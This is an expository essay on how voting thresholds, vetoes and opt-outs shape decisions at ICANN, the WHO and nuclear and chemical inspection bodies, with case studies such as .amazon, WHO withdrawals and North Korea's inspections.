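When all 16 directors are present, ten must vote to reject consensus advice from governments, so seven can block a rejection. An ordinary decision takes nine votes, so the rule adds only one, and with ten directors present it adds none. Policies that substantially affect the internet or outside parties already need a majority of all directors, or nine votes, so for these the 60 per cent rule raises the requirement only when all 16 attend. The managers of country domains have stronger protection than governments do, because the Board must adopt their policy recommendations unless more than 66 per cent of directors, or at least 11 of 16, vote against them.

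In March 2011 the Board approved .xxx, a domain for pornography, despite the GAC's concerns. BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* reports that nine directors voted in favour, three voted against and four abstained. A simple majority was enough at the time. Under the present rule, nine votes out of 16 would have been one too few if the governments' position had counted as consensus advice.

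The Board can act against consensus advice only if at least 60 per cent of directors vote to reject it, but the bylaws set no deadline for carrying out the advice. Delay favours governments that want to stop something, such as a new domain, over those that want ICANN to do something new. BTW Media argues that the rule has its effect mostly before any vote, because directors and staff may drop or soften a proposal to avoid a public quarrel with governments. That effect is hard to measure because a Board that gives way under pressure looks the same as one that agrees.

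Governments recently advised ICANN against using auctions to settle contests between commercial and non-commercial applicants for the same domain. The Board rejected the advice in its original form. After wider consultation, ICANN compromised by keeping auctions as a last resort but letting applicants name a replacement domain, which they can use to avoid a contest.

### The end of American control

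Until 2016 ICANN managed the root under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which had to approve each change before the American company Verisign published it. The US government never used this power to remove a rival's country domain, but other governments had to rely on its restraint. In March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden's first disclosures about American surveillance, the department announced that it would give up its role. One of its conditions was that no government-led or intergovernmental organisation could replace it.

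The weight of governments' advice became one of the main points of dispute. At the time, a simple majority of the Board could reject it, according to CircleID's *DCA Trust Strongly Urges ICANN Board Not to Adopt the Proposed Amendment* (2014). ICANN's *Proposed Bylaws Amendments* (2014) would have raised this threshold to two-thirds of all directors eligible to vote, or 11 of 16, regardless of attendance. An opinion article in The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, objected that this would give governments a privileged position. An early draft from CCWG-Accountability, the working group that wrote ICANN's new accountability rules, also used two-thirds, but the group settled on 60 per cent.

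The group also considered what would happen if the GAC started deciding by majority vote. A coalition of governments could then outvote the United States and still require the Board to negotiate. The GAC can change its own procedures by a simple majority of members present, so its practice of deciding by consensus was a weak safeguard. CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 11* (2016) therefore wrote the definition of consensus into ICANN's bylaws. The GAC may still adopt majority voting, but advice that any member formally opposes no longer has special protection.

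This rule and the ban on government officials serving as directors reassured Washington. Other governments benefited because the package ended the need for American approval of changes to the root, slightly raised the threshold for rejecting their advice and gave them a formal share in new powers over the Board. Some still found it too restrictive. The GAC could not agree to endorse the package but did not object to sending it to the Board.

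ICANN's contract with the US government expired on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge in Texas refused a request from four American states to stop the transfer of oversight. The government lost its contractual power over ICANN but kept legal jurisdiction, because ICANN remained a California corporation subject to American courts and sanctions law.

### The Empowered Community

After the contract ended, ICANN needed another check on its Board. The new rules created the Empowered Community, an association of five groups that represent address registries, country domains, generic domains, ordinary users and governments. It can remove directors, reject budgets and strategic plans, and sue ICANN to enforce its rights. Changes to the most important bylaws need its approval.

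| Action | Groups that must support it | Objections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| Reject a change to an ordinary bylaw | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| Reject a budget or strategic plan | 4 of 5 | 1 |
| Remove the whole Board except the president | 4 of 5 | 1 |

No single group has a veto over these actions. But governments could have gained an unfair advantage by persuading the Board to follow their advice and then helping to defeat any challenge to the result. When four groups must support a challenge, the GAC would have needed only one ally to defeat it.

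The bylaws close this gap with a rule called the *GAC carve-out*. If consensus advice was a material factor in a Board decision, the GAC can comment on a challenge to that decision, but its view does not count. The challenge then needs support from three groups instead of four, so two of the other four groups must withhold support to defeat it.

The carve-out applies only to consensus advice that the Board itself has determined was a material factor in its decision. In a vote to remove the whole Board, the carve-out applies only if an independent panel has also found that the Board broke ICANN's articles or bylaws in following the advice.

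In practice, governments' participation can make little difference. In 2026 the Board proposed changes to the bylaws on oversight of the root functions. The Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) lists four of the five groups as approving the changes, one more than the rule required. The Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) was not listed as approving, although its representative signed the notice.

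### The contest over .amazon

In 2012 the retailer Amazon applied to run .amazon and its Japanese and Chinese equivalents. Brazil and Peru objected on behalf of the Amazon region, which they share with six other countries. ICANN's rules for new domains created a strong presumption that the Board should refuse an application if the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) advised against it by consensus.

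The GAC failed to agree in April 2013, mainly because of American resistance. That July the United States said it would stay neutral. No other government objected, so the GAC advised by consensus that the applications should not proceed. A Board committee accepted the advice in May 2014.

Amazon then took ICANN to an independent review, in which outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN has followed its own rules. In July 2017 a majority of the panel found for Amazon. The GAC had given no reasons for its advice, and the panel held that the Board should have judged for itself whether there was a sound public policy reason to refuse. The panel recommended that the Board reconsider.

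In November 2017 the GAC asked the Board to keep helping the eight countries and Amazon to negotiate. The Board accepted that advice, but the two sides did not reach a settlement. In May 2019 the Board accepted Amazon's proposal, which let the governments block up to 1,500 names of cultural importance and let the eight countries and their regional organisation each use one .amazon address for non-commercial purposes. Colombia asked the Board to reconsider, without success, and .amazon entered the root in 2020.

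The United States influenced both stages without casting a vote on the Board. Its neutrality in 2013 allowed the GAC to issue consensus advice. By 2019 it opposed any further advice, so the eight countries could not obtain a new consensus against the domain. They won some concessions and delayed the domain for years but did not stop it. The case also limits how the Board can use governments' advice, because a decision that merely defers to them may not survive independent review.

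### Proposals for a UN role

Russia and China have long argued that governments should jointly manage the internet's names and addresses. The UN's World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which ended in Tunis in 2005, was the first major contest over this. China, Iran, Brazil and others wanted an intergovernmental body to oversee the system, but the United States refused. The summit instead created the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and civil society discuss policy but cannot make binding decisions.

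In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct to the UN General Assembly that called for "multilateral, transparent and democratic" management of the internet. The next year, at a treaty conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in Dubai, Russia, China and several Arab states proposed that governments should have equal rights to manage names and addresses. They withdrew the proposal, and the conference passed a milder, non-binding resolution supporting an equal role for all governments in internet governance. Even so, only 89 of the 144 eligible delegations signed the treaty, and the United States and most European countries refused. The sponsors could win a majority in a UN body, but that gave them no control over the root.

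Russia and China again called for a larger ITU role in a joint statement in 2021. The UN then reviewed the Tunis agreements for their twentieth anniversary. According to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*, the General Assembly adopted the outcome by consensus on 17 December 2025. The outcome made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and did not transfer ICANN's work to any UN body.

Many disagreements over the WSIS+20 text remained, according to Afnic, the registry for France's .fr domain, but nobody called a vote. CircleID's *WSIS+20 a small light of hope in a darkening political landscape* reports that India found the text not ambitious enough. Governments that wanted more could accept it easily, because it did not bind them and they could raise the matter again. The next full review is due in 2035, but they can return to the matter sooner at ITU conferences.

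### Why rivals still share one root

No treaty obliges a country to use ICANN's root. Network operators choose which root their computers consult, and a government could order those on its territory to use another. If the two roots then diverged, the same address might lead to different places, or to nothing, depending on where the user was. A breakaway root is of little use until many others adopt it, so the first country to leave would suffer most of the harm.

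The history before 2016 suggests that the drawbacks of leaving the common root have done more to keep countries on it than the decision rules have. China and Russia used the root for years while the United States approved every change to it. China also stayed out of the GAC from 2001 to 2009 because of a dispute over Taiwan's participation, but Chinese networks kept using the common root.

Sharing a root also requires little of governments by the standard of Downs and his co-authors. Governments can block websites at home without leaving the shared root, as China does on a large scale. They largely control their own country domains, and in 2010 ICANN added .рф for Russia and .中国 for China, which met a long-standing demand for names in non-Latin scripts. Governments also cannot put pressure on ICANN by withholding dues, because its funding comes mainly from fees paid by companies that manage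 and sell domain names.

The rules probably helped in a smaller way, by making it harder for any government to use the root against a rival. Days after Russia's invasion in February 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's country domains. ICANN refused within days, saying that its role was to keep the system working and that it had no power to impose sanctions. If Ukraine's supporters had sought consensus advice from the GAC, Russia alone could have blocked it by objecting.

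Russia has not relied on these protections. A 2019 law, passed after the United States had given up its contract, provides for a national domain name system that could keep working if the country lost access to the global one. The system protects Russia against exclusion, but it also makes it easier for Russia to leave the common root by choice.

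## Majority rule with a right to opt out: the WHO

Each WHO member has one vote, whatever it pays, and a majority can pass new health rules against the wishes of the United States, Russia or China. An outvoted government can decline most of those rules and remain a member. ICANN's root offers a similar freedom, since it binds only those who choose to use it.

### How the Health Assembly decides

The WHO's Health Assembly meets once a year. The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* requires two-thirds of the members present and voting to approve important questions, including treaties and changes to the Constitution, and a simple majority to approve other questions. The Assembly's own rules add the size of the budget and the suspension of a member's vote to the list of important questions. If 194 members vote, an ordinary decision takes 98 votes and an important one takes 130.

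| Type of decision | Vote needed | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Simple majority | Nobody | Code on marketing baby formula (1981) |
| Regulation (Articles 21 and 22) | Simple majority | All members except those that object in time | International Health Regulations |
| Treaty (Article 19) | Two-thirds | Members that accept it | Tobacco convention (2003) |
| Change to the Constitution (Article 73) | Two-thirds, then acceptance by two-thirds of all members | All members | Larger Executive Board |

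A government that does nothing stays outside a WHO treaty but is bound by a WHO regulation, even one it voted against. If it does not accept a treaty within 18 months, it only has to explain why. To avoid a regulation, it must tell the Director-General within a set period that it rejects the text or accepts it only with reservations. The Constitution limits regulations to five technical subjects, including quarantine, the naming of diseases and the safety of medicines.

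Whether states must opt in to a rule or opt out of it makes a large difference to how many it covers. Eighteen months after the Assembly adopted the tobacco convention in 2003, 40 of the WHO's 192 members had ratified it. China and Russia later joined, but the United States signed and never ratified. By contrast, changes to the International Health Regulations that the Assembly adopted in June 2024 bound more than 180 states within 16 months.

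Members cannot opt out of amendments to the Constitution, which bind even those that voted against them. The conference that wrote the Constitution in 1946 recorded that a member need not stay in the WHO if an amendment changed its obligations without its agreement. Members also have some protection because an amendment takes effect only once enough states accept it. In 1965 the Assembly approved an amendment that would let it expel members for practising racial discrimination, but the amendment has not taken effect because too few states have accepted it.

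The United States has lost votes in the Assembly. In 1981 it cast the only vote against the code on marketing baby formula, which passed 118 to 1. The code was a recommendation, so it did not legally bind the United States.

### The Executive Board

The Assembly elects 34 member states to the Executive Board for three-year terms, and each appoints a person with technical expertise in health. Each of the WHO's six regions must have at least three seats. Unlike the IAEA's Statute, the WHO's Constitution reserves no seats for major powers.

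The Board prepares the Assembly's agenda, carries out its decisions and nominates candidates for Director-General, one of whom the Assembly appoints. It can authorise emergency measures against an epidemic without waiting for the next Assembly. It uses the same majorities as the Assembly, so if all 34 members vote, 18 can carry an ordinary decision and 23 an important one. Losing a seat on this Board matters less to a powerful state than losing one on the IAEA Board, because the WHO's Board cannot adopt a treaty or regulation and a state without a seat can still vote in the Assembly.

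### Opting out of the health regulations

The International Health Regulations require states to report events that may become international health emergencies. The Assembly adopted the current version in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. States that are not WHO members can also join, and the Regulations now have 197 parties.

After COVID-19, governments proposed more than 300 changes to the International Health Regulations. The Assembly adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, call the amendments the most significant reform since 2005. The amendments established equity and solidarity as principles for interpreting the regulations and created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, says they gave the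 WHO no new powers.

The Director-General notified governments of the changes on 19 September 2024. They had ten months to object, and the changes took effect twelve months after the notice. Slides in WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization* list them as in force for 184 of the 197 parties. Nine states remained under the previous version: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, the Philippines and the United States. Canada later changed its position.

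Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia were also outside the 2024 changes, for a different reason. They had opted out of amendments adopted in 2022 that shortened the period for objecting from 18 months to ten, so they still had 18 months to object to the 2024 changes.

Governments sometimes object for procedural reasons rather than because they dislike the rules. Austria objected because its parliament had not had time to approve them. Approval also required legislation in Germany, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*. A rule that treats silence as consent works badly where a constitution requires a parliamentary vote.

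The United States objected to the substance of the changes. The Biden administration had welcomed them, but the Trump administration rejected them in July 2025, the day before the deadline, saying that they violated American sovereignty, according to The Brussels Times' *USA rejects WHO amendments to combat pandemics*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. also complained that the changes did too little about the WHO's susceptibility to political influence, as Daily Sabah's *Trump withdraws US from WHO’s pandemic reforms* reported. The government was already leaving the WHO, but it objected separately because a country can be a party to the regulations without being a WHO member.

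Accepting only part of the regulations is harder than rejecting all of them. If a third of the other parties object to a state's reservation, the dispute can go to the Assembly, which can refuse the reservation by a simple majority.

The opt-out clearly helps the WHO bring many states under one set of rules quickly, but wide acceptance is weaker evidence that states obey those rules. By the standard of Downs and his co-authors, acceptance shows little when the rules require few changes, and the WHO's regulations carry no penalties.

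### The Pandemic Agreement

The Assembly used the treaty route for the Pandemic Agreement, which covers pandemic preparation and access to vaccines and treatments. On 19 May 2025 a committee of the whole Assembly approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, after Slovakia asked for a vote. Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy and Poland were among the abstainers. China voted in favour and the United States took no part. The full Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day.

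The treatment of abstentions mattered less politically at the WHO than at CERN, but it did affect the threshold. In committee, the agreement needed two-thirds of the 124 votes cast, or 83, and received all 124. If the rule had required two-thirds of all 194 members, the agreement would have needed 130 votes and fallen six short.

The Assembly's vote did not bring the agreement into force. States cannot sign or ratify it until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

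The annex is a bargain between countries where new diseases may appear and countries that make vaccines. Governments would quickly share samples and genetic data, and participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO, at least half of that as a donation. Negotiators missed their first deadline, the Assembly of May 2026. They now aim to finish in time for the next Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

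In September 2026 governments still disagreed about which pathogens the annex should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and how an advisory group should report (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and the sharing of benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). A two-thirds majority could adopt a text over remaining objections, but vaccine-producing countries could then decline to ratify it, which would leave the agreement with few vaccines to share.

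The same split appeared at the United Nations in October 2026, when the General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics with only the United States, Israel and Argentina voting against it (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*).

### The COVID-19 mission to China

The WHO cannot inspect a country or its laboratories without the government's consent, whereas the IAEA's inspectors have rights of access that states accept in advance. The WHO's Constitution allows it to give emergency aid if a government requests or accepts it, to do research with a country's institutions if the government agrees, and to deal directly with national health bodies by agreement. Under the health regulations, it can ask a government to verify reports of an outbreak and offer to help on the spot. If the government refuses, the WHO can share what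 it knows with other states. The Director-General can also declare an international emergency over the affected country's objections.

The search for the origin of COVID-19 showed the effect. In April 2020 Scott Morrison, Australia's prime minister, suggested giving WHO investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors. In May the Assembly instead adopted by consensus a resolution asking the Director-General to help identify the source of the virus through cooperative field missions. China could support the resolution because it kept control over access. That same week, China imposed a heavy tariff on Australian barley, which it described as a trade measure and many Australians saw as retaliation.

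The WHO and China spent months negotiating terms for a joint study by 17 Chinese and 17 international experts. In early January 2021, some of the international experts had already set out when they learned that China had not finished approving their entry. They reached Wuhan on 14 January, spent two weeks in quarantine and left in February. Chinese scientists had done most of the studies beforehand. The visitors received summaries of the 174 earliest known cases but not all the underlying patient data they had requested.

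The joint report, published that March, called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's Director-General, said the team had not examined that possibility thoroughly enough. In July the WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of Wuhan laboratories, and China refused. In June 2025 another WHO expert group concluded that the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals, but said it could not exclude a laboratory accident without information China had not provided.

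Weighted votes or a different threshold would not have secured access, since the Assembly has no power to compel it by any majority. In January 2022 the United States proposed a modest change to the regulations that would have given states 48 hours to accept or refuse an offer of help from the WHO and required them to explain a refusal. Governments adopted shorter deadlines for future amendments that year, but not this proposal.

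### Leaving a body that has no exit clause

The WHO's Constitution has no procedure for withdrawal. In February 1949 the Soviet Union became the first member to announce that it was leaving, together with Ukraine and Byelorussia, Soviet republics whose separate seats gave Moscow three votes in all. Most Soviet allies followed by 1950. Soviet officials complained that the WHO had a bloated administration, cost too much and did too little to prevent disease.

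The WHO did not accept that the Soviet Union and other departing members had left, and classed them as inactive, according to Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* (2026). This made it easy to return. The Soviet Union announced its return in 1955 and was taking part again by 1957. The Assembly asked returning members for only 5 per cent of the dues for the years they had missed. In 1958 the Soviet delegation proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, and both the Soviet Union and the United States contributed to it.

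The United States had a stronger legal basis for leaving. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw on a year's notice, provided the country paid its dues in full for the current financial year. The other members accepted these terms. President Trump first gave notice in 2020, but President Biden cancelled it before it took effect. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026.

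The United States had not met the financial condition for withdrawal because it still owed $260 million for 2024 and 2025, according to Ratopati's *WHO Executive Board Sidesteps US Declaration to Withdraw from Organization*. When the Executive Board discussed the withdrawal in February 2026, Israel was the only one of its 34 members to speak (Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026)). The United States then missed the May Assembly for the first time, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. The other member states could not have forced it by vote to attend or pay.

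Argentina had no such reservation. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the formal records of WHO membership, received Argentina's withdrawal notice on 17 March 2025. The UN's chief lawyer could not determine whether the notice was valid and said she would be guided by the Assembly, according to WHO's *Colaboración dentro del sistema de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). Tedros advised the Board in January 2026 that the withdrawal "should not be accepted as effective", Think Global Health reported. The Board nevertheless recommended recognising it, approving a draft from Argentina and Israel without objection.

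The Assembly did not follow the Board. On 22 May 2026 it agreed by consensus to note Argentina's letter, adding that it would always welcome the country's cooperation and that no further action was desirable "at this stage" (Agence France-Presse report carried by the Bangladeshi news agency BSS, 2026). The wording closely follows the Assembly's response to the Soviet bloc in 1950. According to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Assembly Declines Argentina's Withdrawal*, the decision avoided setting a precedent for other withdrawals and left Argentina's legal status unresolved.

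Argentina no longer takes part in the WHO, so in practice it has left. It remains a member of the Pan American Health Organization, which serves as the WHO's office for the Americas but has its own budget and governing bodies (Health Policy Watch's *Argentina Says It's Not Withdrawing from Pan American Health Organization*). Countries in the Americas can therefore leave the WHO and keep much of the regional cooperation, which members elsewhere cannot do.

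### What the leavers objected to

In his January 2025 order, Trump gave four main reasons for leaving the WHO. He accused it of mishandling COVID-19, failing to reform and giving in to political pressure from member states, and he complained that American payments were too high compared with China's. Argentina's government criticised the WHO for its handling of the pandemic, including its support for lockdowns, and for its lack of independence from some governments. Neither government gave voting weight as a reason, and the Soviet Union did not do so in 1949 either.

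The American complaint about money comes closest to an objection to equal votes, since the United States owed 22 per cent of members' compulsory dues and had one vote in 194. But it asked for lower dues, not more votes. Weighting votes by dues would not have helped it much against China, its main rival, whose share has risen to 20 per cent. The United States also had influence outside voting. It was expected to contribute nearly $1 billion for 2024–25, of which only about $260 million was the dues it later left unpaid (Health Policy Watch's *Argentina Withdraws from WHO, Executive Board Pauses Approval of New Resolutions*), and it could direct much of the rest to programmes it favoured.

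China has had less cause to complain about equal votes. The Assembly has repeatedly declined to consider inviting Taiwan as an observer, despite American support. Russia has lost important votes and stayed. In May 2022 the Assembly condemned its attacks on Ukraine's health system by 88 votes to 12, with 53 abstentions, and European members voted to move a WHO office out of Moscow. Health Policy Watch's *Days After US Leaves WHO, Israel Warns it Faces Pressure to Withdraw* reports that Russia was still complaining of bias at the Board in early 2026. Russia's record is better evidence of commitment than China's because the decisions went against Russia, although they did it little harm beyond embarrassment and the loss of the office.

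### The cost of losing the largest donor

Argentina's departure made little difference to the budget, since its dues for 2024–25 were about $8 million. The US withdrawal forced large cuts. In May 2025 the Assembly approved a core budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than the $5.3 billion the WHO had first proposed. By February 2026 the WHO had laid off 1,241 people and lost another 1,162 in other ways, according to Particle.news' *WHO Board Weighs U.S. Withdrawal as Agency Seeks $1 Billion*. The Executive Board also became slower to approve new programmes, because it wanted to know their cost first.

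Members have responded by raising their dues, which they aim eventually to increase to half of the budget. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that Tedros told the Board he wanted a WHO that was no longer "a contractor to the biggest donors". In May 2025, China promised $500 million over five years. That is about $100 million a year, or roughly a fifth of the yearly sum expected from the United States in 2024–25.

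## Inspection rights and who can stop an inspection

States that join an inspection treaty consent to inspections in advance, whereas the WHO has to seek permission for each mission. The treaty also sets out who may request an inspection, who can stop it and what the host may keep hidden. The host can still refuse entry, but doing so violates the treaty.

### What the IAEA can demand

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) is the model for the safeguards agreements that states without nuclear weapons sign under the NPT. It provides for routine inspections that need no vote. The agency's staff decide when to go. They give at least a day's notice for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent and a week's notice for most others, and they can make some visits unannounced.

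Routine inspections cover only part of a state's nuclear activity. Inspectors can visit agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities and spend at most 50 inspector-days a year at a reactor. A state can also take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that the NPT does not forbid, such as fuel for submarines. It must tell the agency but does not have to reveal classified details.

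The agency can seek a *special inspection*, which may include undeclared places, when it considers a state's information inadequate. Its staff must first consult the state and get its agreement to any extra access. If the state refuses, the Board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to provide it without delay, even if the dispute has gone to arbitration. In practice, then, a special inspection of an unwilling state follows a green-light rule, because it needs an ordinary majority of the Board in favour.

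A state can also reject individual inspectors. Under the 1972 model, the Director General proposes a name and the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts. If it objects, the agency must propose someone else. If the state refuses repeatedly, the only check is that the Board may consider the refusals. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, condemned the decision but acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted it.

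After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting routinely. The Board responded in 1997 with a model *Additional Protocol*, which more than 140 states have since brought into force. Those states must report on more of their nuclear activities, including research and uranium mining. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and can go to other locations to resolve specific questions. Individual inspectors also count as accepted unless the state objects within three months, a reversal of the previous default. But joining the protocol is voluntary. Iran applied it provisionally from 2016 and stopped in February 2021.

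### Why the nuclear-weapon states choose what inspectors see

The NPT exempts the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises from inspection: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Its safeguards are meant to show that a country is not turning civil nuclear material into bombs, so they would prove little in a country that may legally make them.

During the negotiations, West Germany, Japan and Italy objected to this exemption. They complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose trade secrets while their American and British competitors faced none. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civil plants to the IAEA, and Britain made a similar offer. France, the Soviet Union and China later did the same.

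Under these *voluntary offers*, the state decides what the agency may inspect. Britain's current agreement (UK government, 2018), published as the country prepared to leave Euratom, requires Britain to give the agency a list of civil facilities. Britain can remove a facility from the list at any time for national security reasons. The agency chooses which listed facilities to inspect, but inspects few of them because its budget is limited.

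All five states hold designated seats on the Board, so they vote on whether to demand access to other states, though the Board has no practical way to demand access to them. An authority whose main purpose was to inspect these five states could not protect them in this way.

### North Korea, 1993 to 2003

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, and its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors' samples suggested several operations between 1989 and 1991, so North Korea might have hidden more plutonium. American satellite pictures also showed two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to hold waste from the additional operations.

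In February 1993 Hans Blix, then Director General of the IAEA, requested a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea replied that they were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. On 25 February the Board decided that access was "essential and urgent" and gave North Korea a month to comply.

On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, which requires three months' notice. A safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT, so leaving would have ended all inspections, including routine ones. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against, and reported it to the Security Council. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect.

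Inspectors returned for limited work but never reached the two sites. In spring 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the rods that could have shown how much plutonium it had made. That June it left the IAEA, though it remained in the NPT.

The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. North Korea could put off full inspections until a significant part of the reactor project was complete. The freeze lasted eight years. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme, and oil deliveries stopped. North Korea removed the agency's seals and expelled its inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it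 announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The Board's voting rules worked as intended in this case. A large majority used the strongest power available, and the two votes against could not block it. The inspection failed because North Korea refused it and could end its obligation by leaving the NPT. Monitoring lasted longest when the country received something in return, but that arrangement left the original question about the plutonium unanswered.

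The outcome may have made the IAEA more cautious. From 2008 Syria refused return visits to a bombed site that the agency judged very likely to have been a reactor, but the agency did not request a special inspection. Newsday (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Board again called access "essential and urgent", this time in Iran, which had kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites for a year.

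### Challenge inspections of chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and has 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Under its article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can request a *challenge inspection* anywhere on another member's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspection body in The Hague, carries out the inspection. FDD (2021), a hawkish Washington think tank, notes that the OPCW cannot request one itself.

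The Director-General checks only that the request meets the formal requirements, and must notify the host at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. The Executive Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention.

Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, three-quarters of all 41 Council members, although neither the requesting state nor the host can vote. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and any nine of them can keep the inspection going by not voting to stop it. Western states hold ten seats. If one of them requested an inspection of a Council member from another region, the other nine could ensure that it went ahead, even if all 30 other eligible members voted to stop it.

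Afterwards the Council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right, and can consider making it pay some of the cost.

### On-site inspections under the test-ban treaty

The test-ban treaty provides for a worldwide network of sensors that detect the shock waves and radioactive traces of nuclear explosions. Only a state can request an on-site inspection. The request can be based on data from this network, the state's own technical evidence or both, according to the treaty text in *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a report by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

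The host has 72 hours to explain the suspicious event. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of the request, and inspectors must arrive within six days of it. As under the chemical treaty, the two states in dispute cannot vote. If both sit on the Council, approval requires 30 votes from the other 49 members, so 20 of them can block an inspection by abstaining or voting against it.

Inspectors send the Council a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all its members votes to end it. Drilling for radioactive samples, the most intrusive step, needs a new vote in favour, as does extending the inspection beyond 60 days.

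| Decision | Votes needed | If too few vote that way |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA routine inspection | None | Not applicable |
| IAEA demand for "essential and urgent" access | 18 of 35 in favour, if all vote | No demand |
| Chemical challenge inspection | 31 of 41 to stop it | It goes ahead |
| Test-ban inspection | 30 of 51 in favour | It does not start |
| Test-ban inspection after the progress report | 26 of 51 to stop it | It continues |
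| Test-ban drilling | 26 of 51 in favour | No drilling |

If half of the members entitled to vote support a request, a fifth oppose it and the rest abstain, the inspection goes ahead under the chemical council's rules but not under the test-ban council's. On the chemical council, about eight of 39 members would vote to stop the inspection, and stopping it takes 31 votes. On the test-ban council, about 25 of 49 would vote in favour, and approval takes 30. Many governments prefer to abstain when two major powers are in dispute, so whether inspections proceed by default would matter most in those cases.

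### Why negotiators chose opposite defaults

*Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the test-ban talks, attributes the difference partly to the order of events. In 1984 the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the chemical treaty. The Soviet Union had long resisted intrusive inspections, and some observers thought Washington expected it to refuse. When Mikhail Gorbachev indicated in 1988 that he would accept, American defence and intelligence agencies had to consider what foreign inspectors might see at their own sites. In July 1991 the United States proposed a much slower and weaker procedure.

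China, India, Iran and Pakistan cautiously supported the weaker version, but Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands opposed it. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme strengthened the case for surprise visits to undeclared sites. Australia then proposed a compromise that kept short-notice inspections but included British ideas for protecting secrets, and the United States accepted it.

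Many of the same officials later negotiated the test ban between 1994 and 1996. This time the United States wanted a red-light rule, because aftershocks and some radioactive gases fade within days or weeks. China, India, Pakistan and Israel wanted inspections to be a rare last resort. Israel feared that hostile neighbours would use them to get into its nuclear centre at Dimona, and China feared espionage. Russia also wanted a two-thirds vote before an inspection could begin.

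China and Pakistan objected particularly to evidence from national intelligence, which only a few countries could collect. China had a recent grievance over the *Yinhe*, a Chinese ship that the United States accused in 1993 of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. A search in Saudi Arabia found none.

France and Australia suggested that the type of evidence should determine whether an inspection went ahead by default. In Australia's version, if the treaty's own sensors had detected an event, the inspection would go ahead unless two-thirds of the Council opposed it. If the request relied only on national intelligence, two-thirds would have to approve it. The proposal would have addressed the fear of false accusations without slowing inspections that relied on shared data. The negotiators did not adopt it, and the final treaty has the same threshold for both kinds of evidence.

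The chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, proposed that an inspection should need a simple majority of the Council, or 26 votes. China wanted two-thirds, or 34, and warned that it would not sign otherwise. In August 1996 the United States and China settled on 30. Stephen Ledogar, the American negotiator, acknowledged China's fear that the United States and its allies would outnumber it on the Council, though he did not think it justified.

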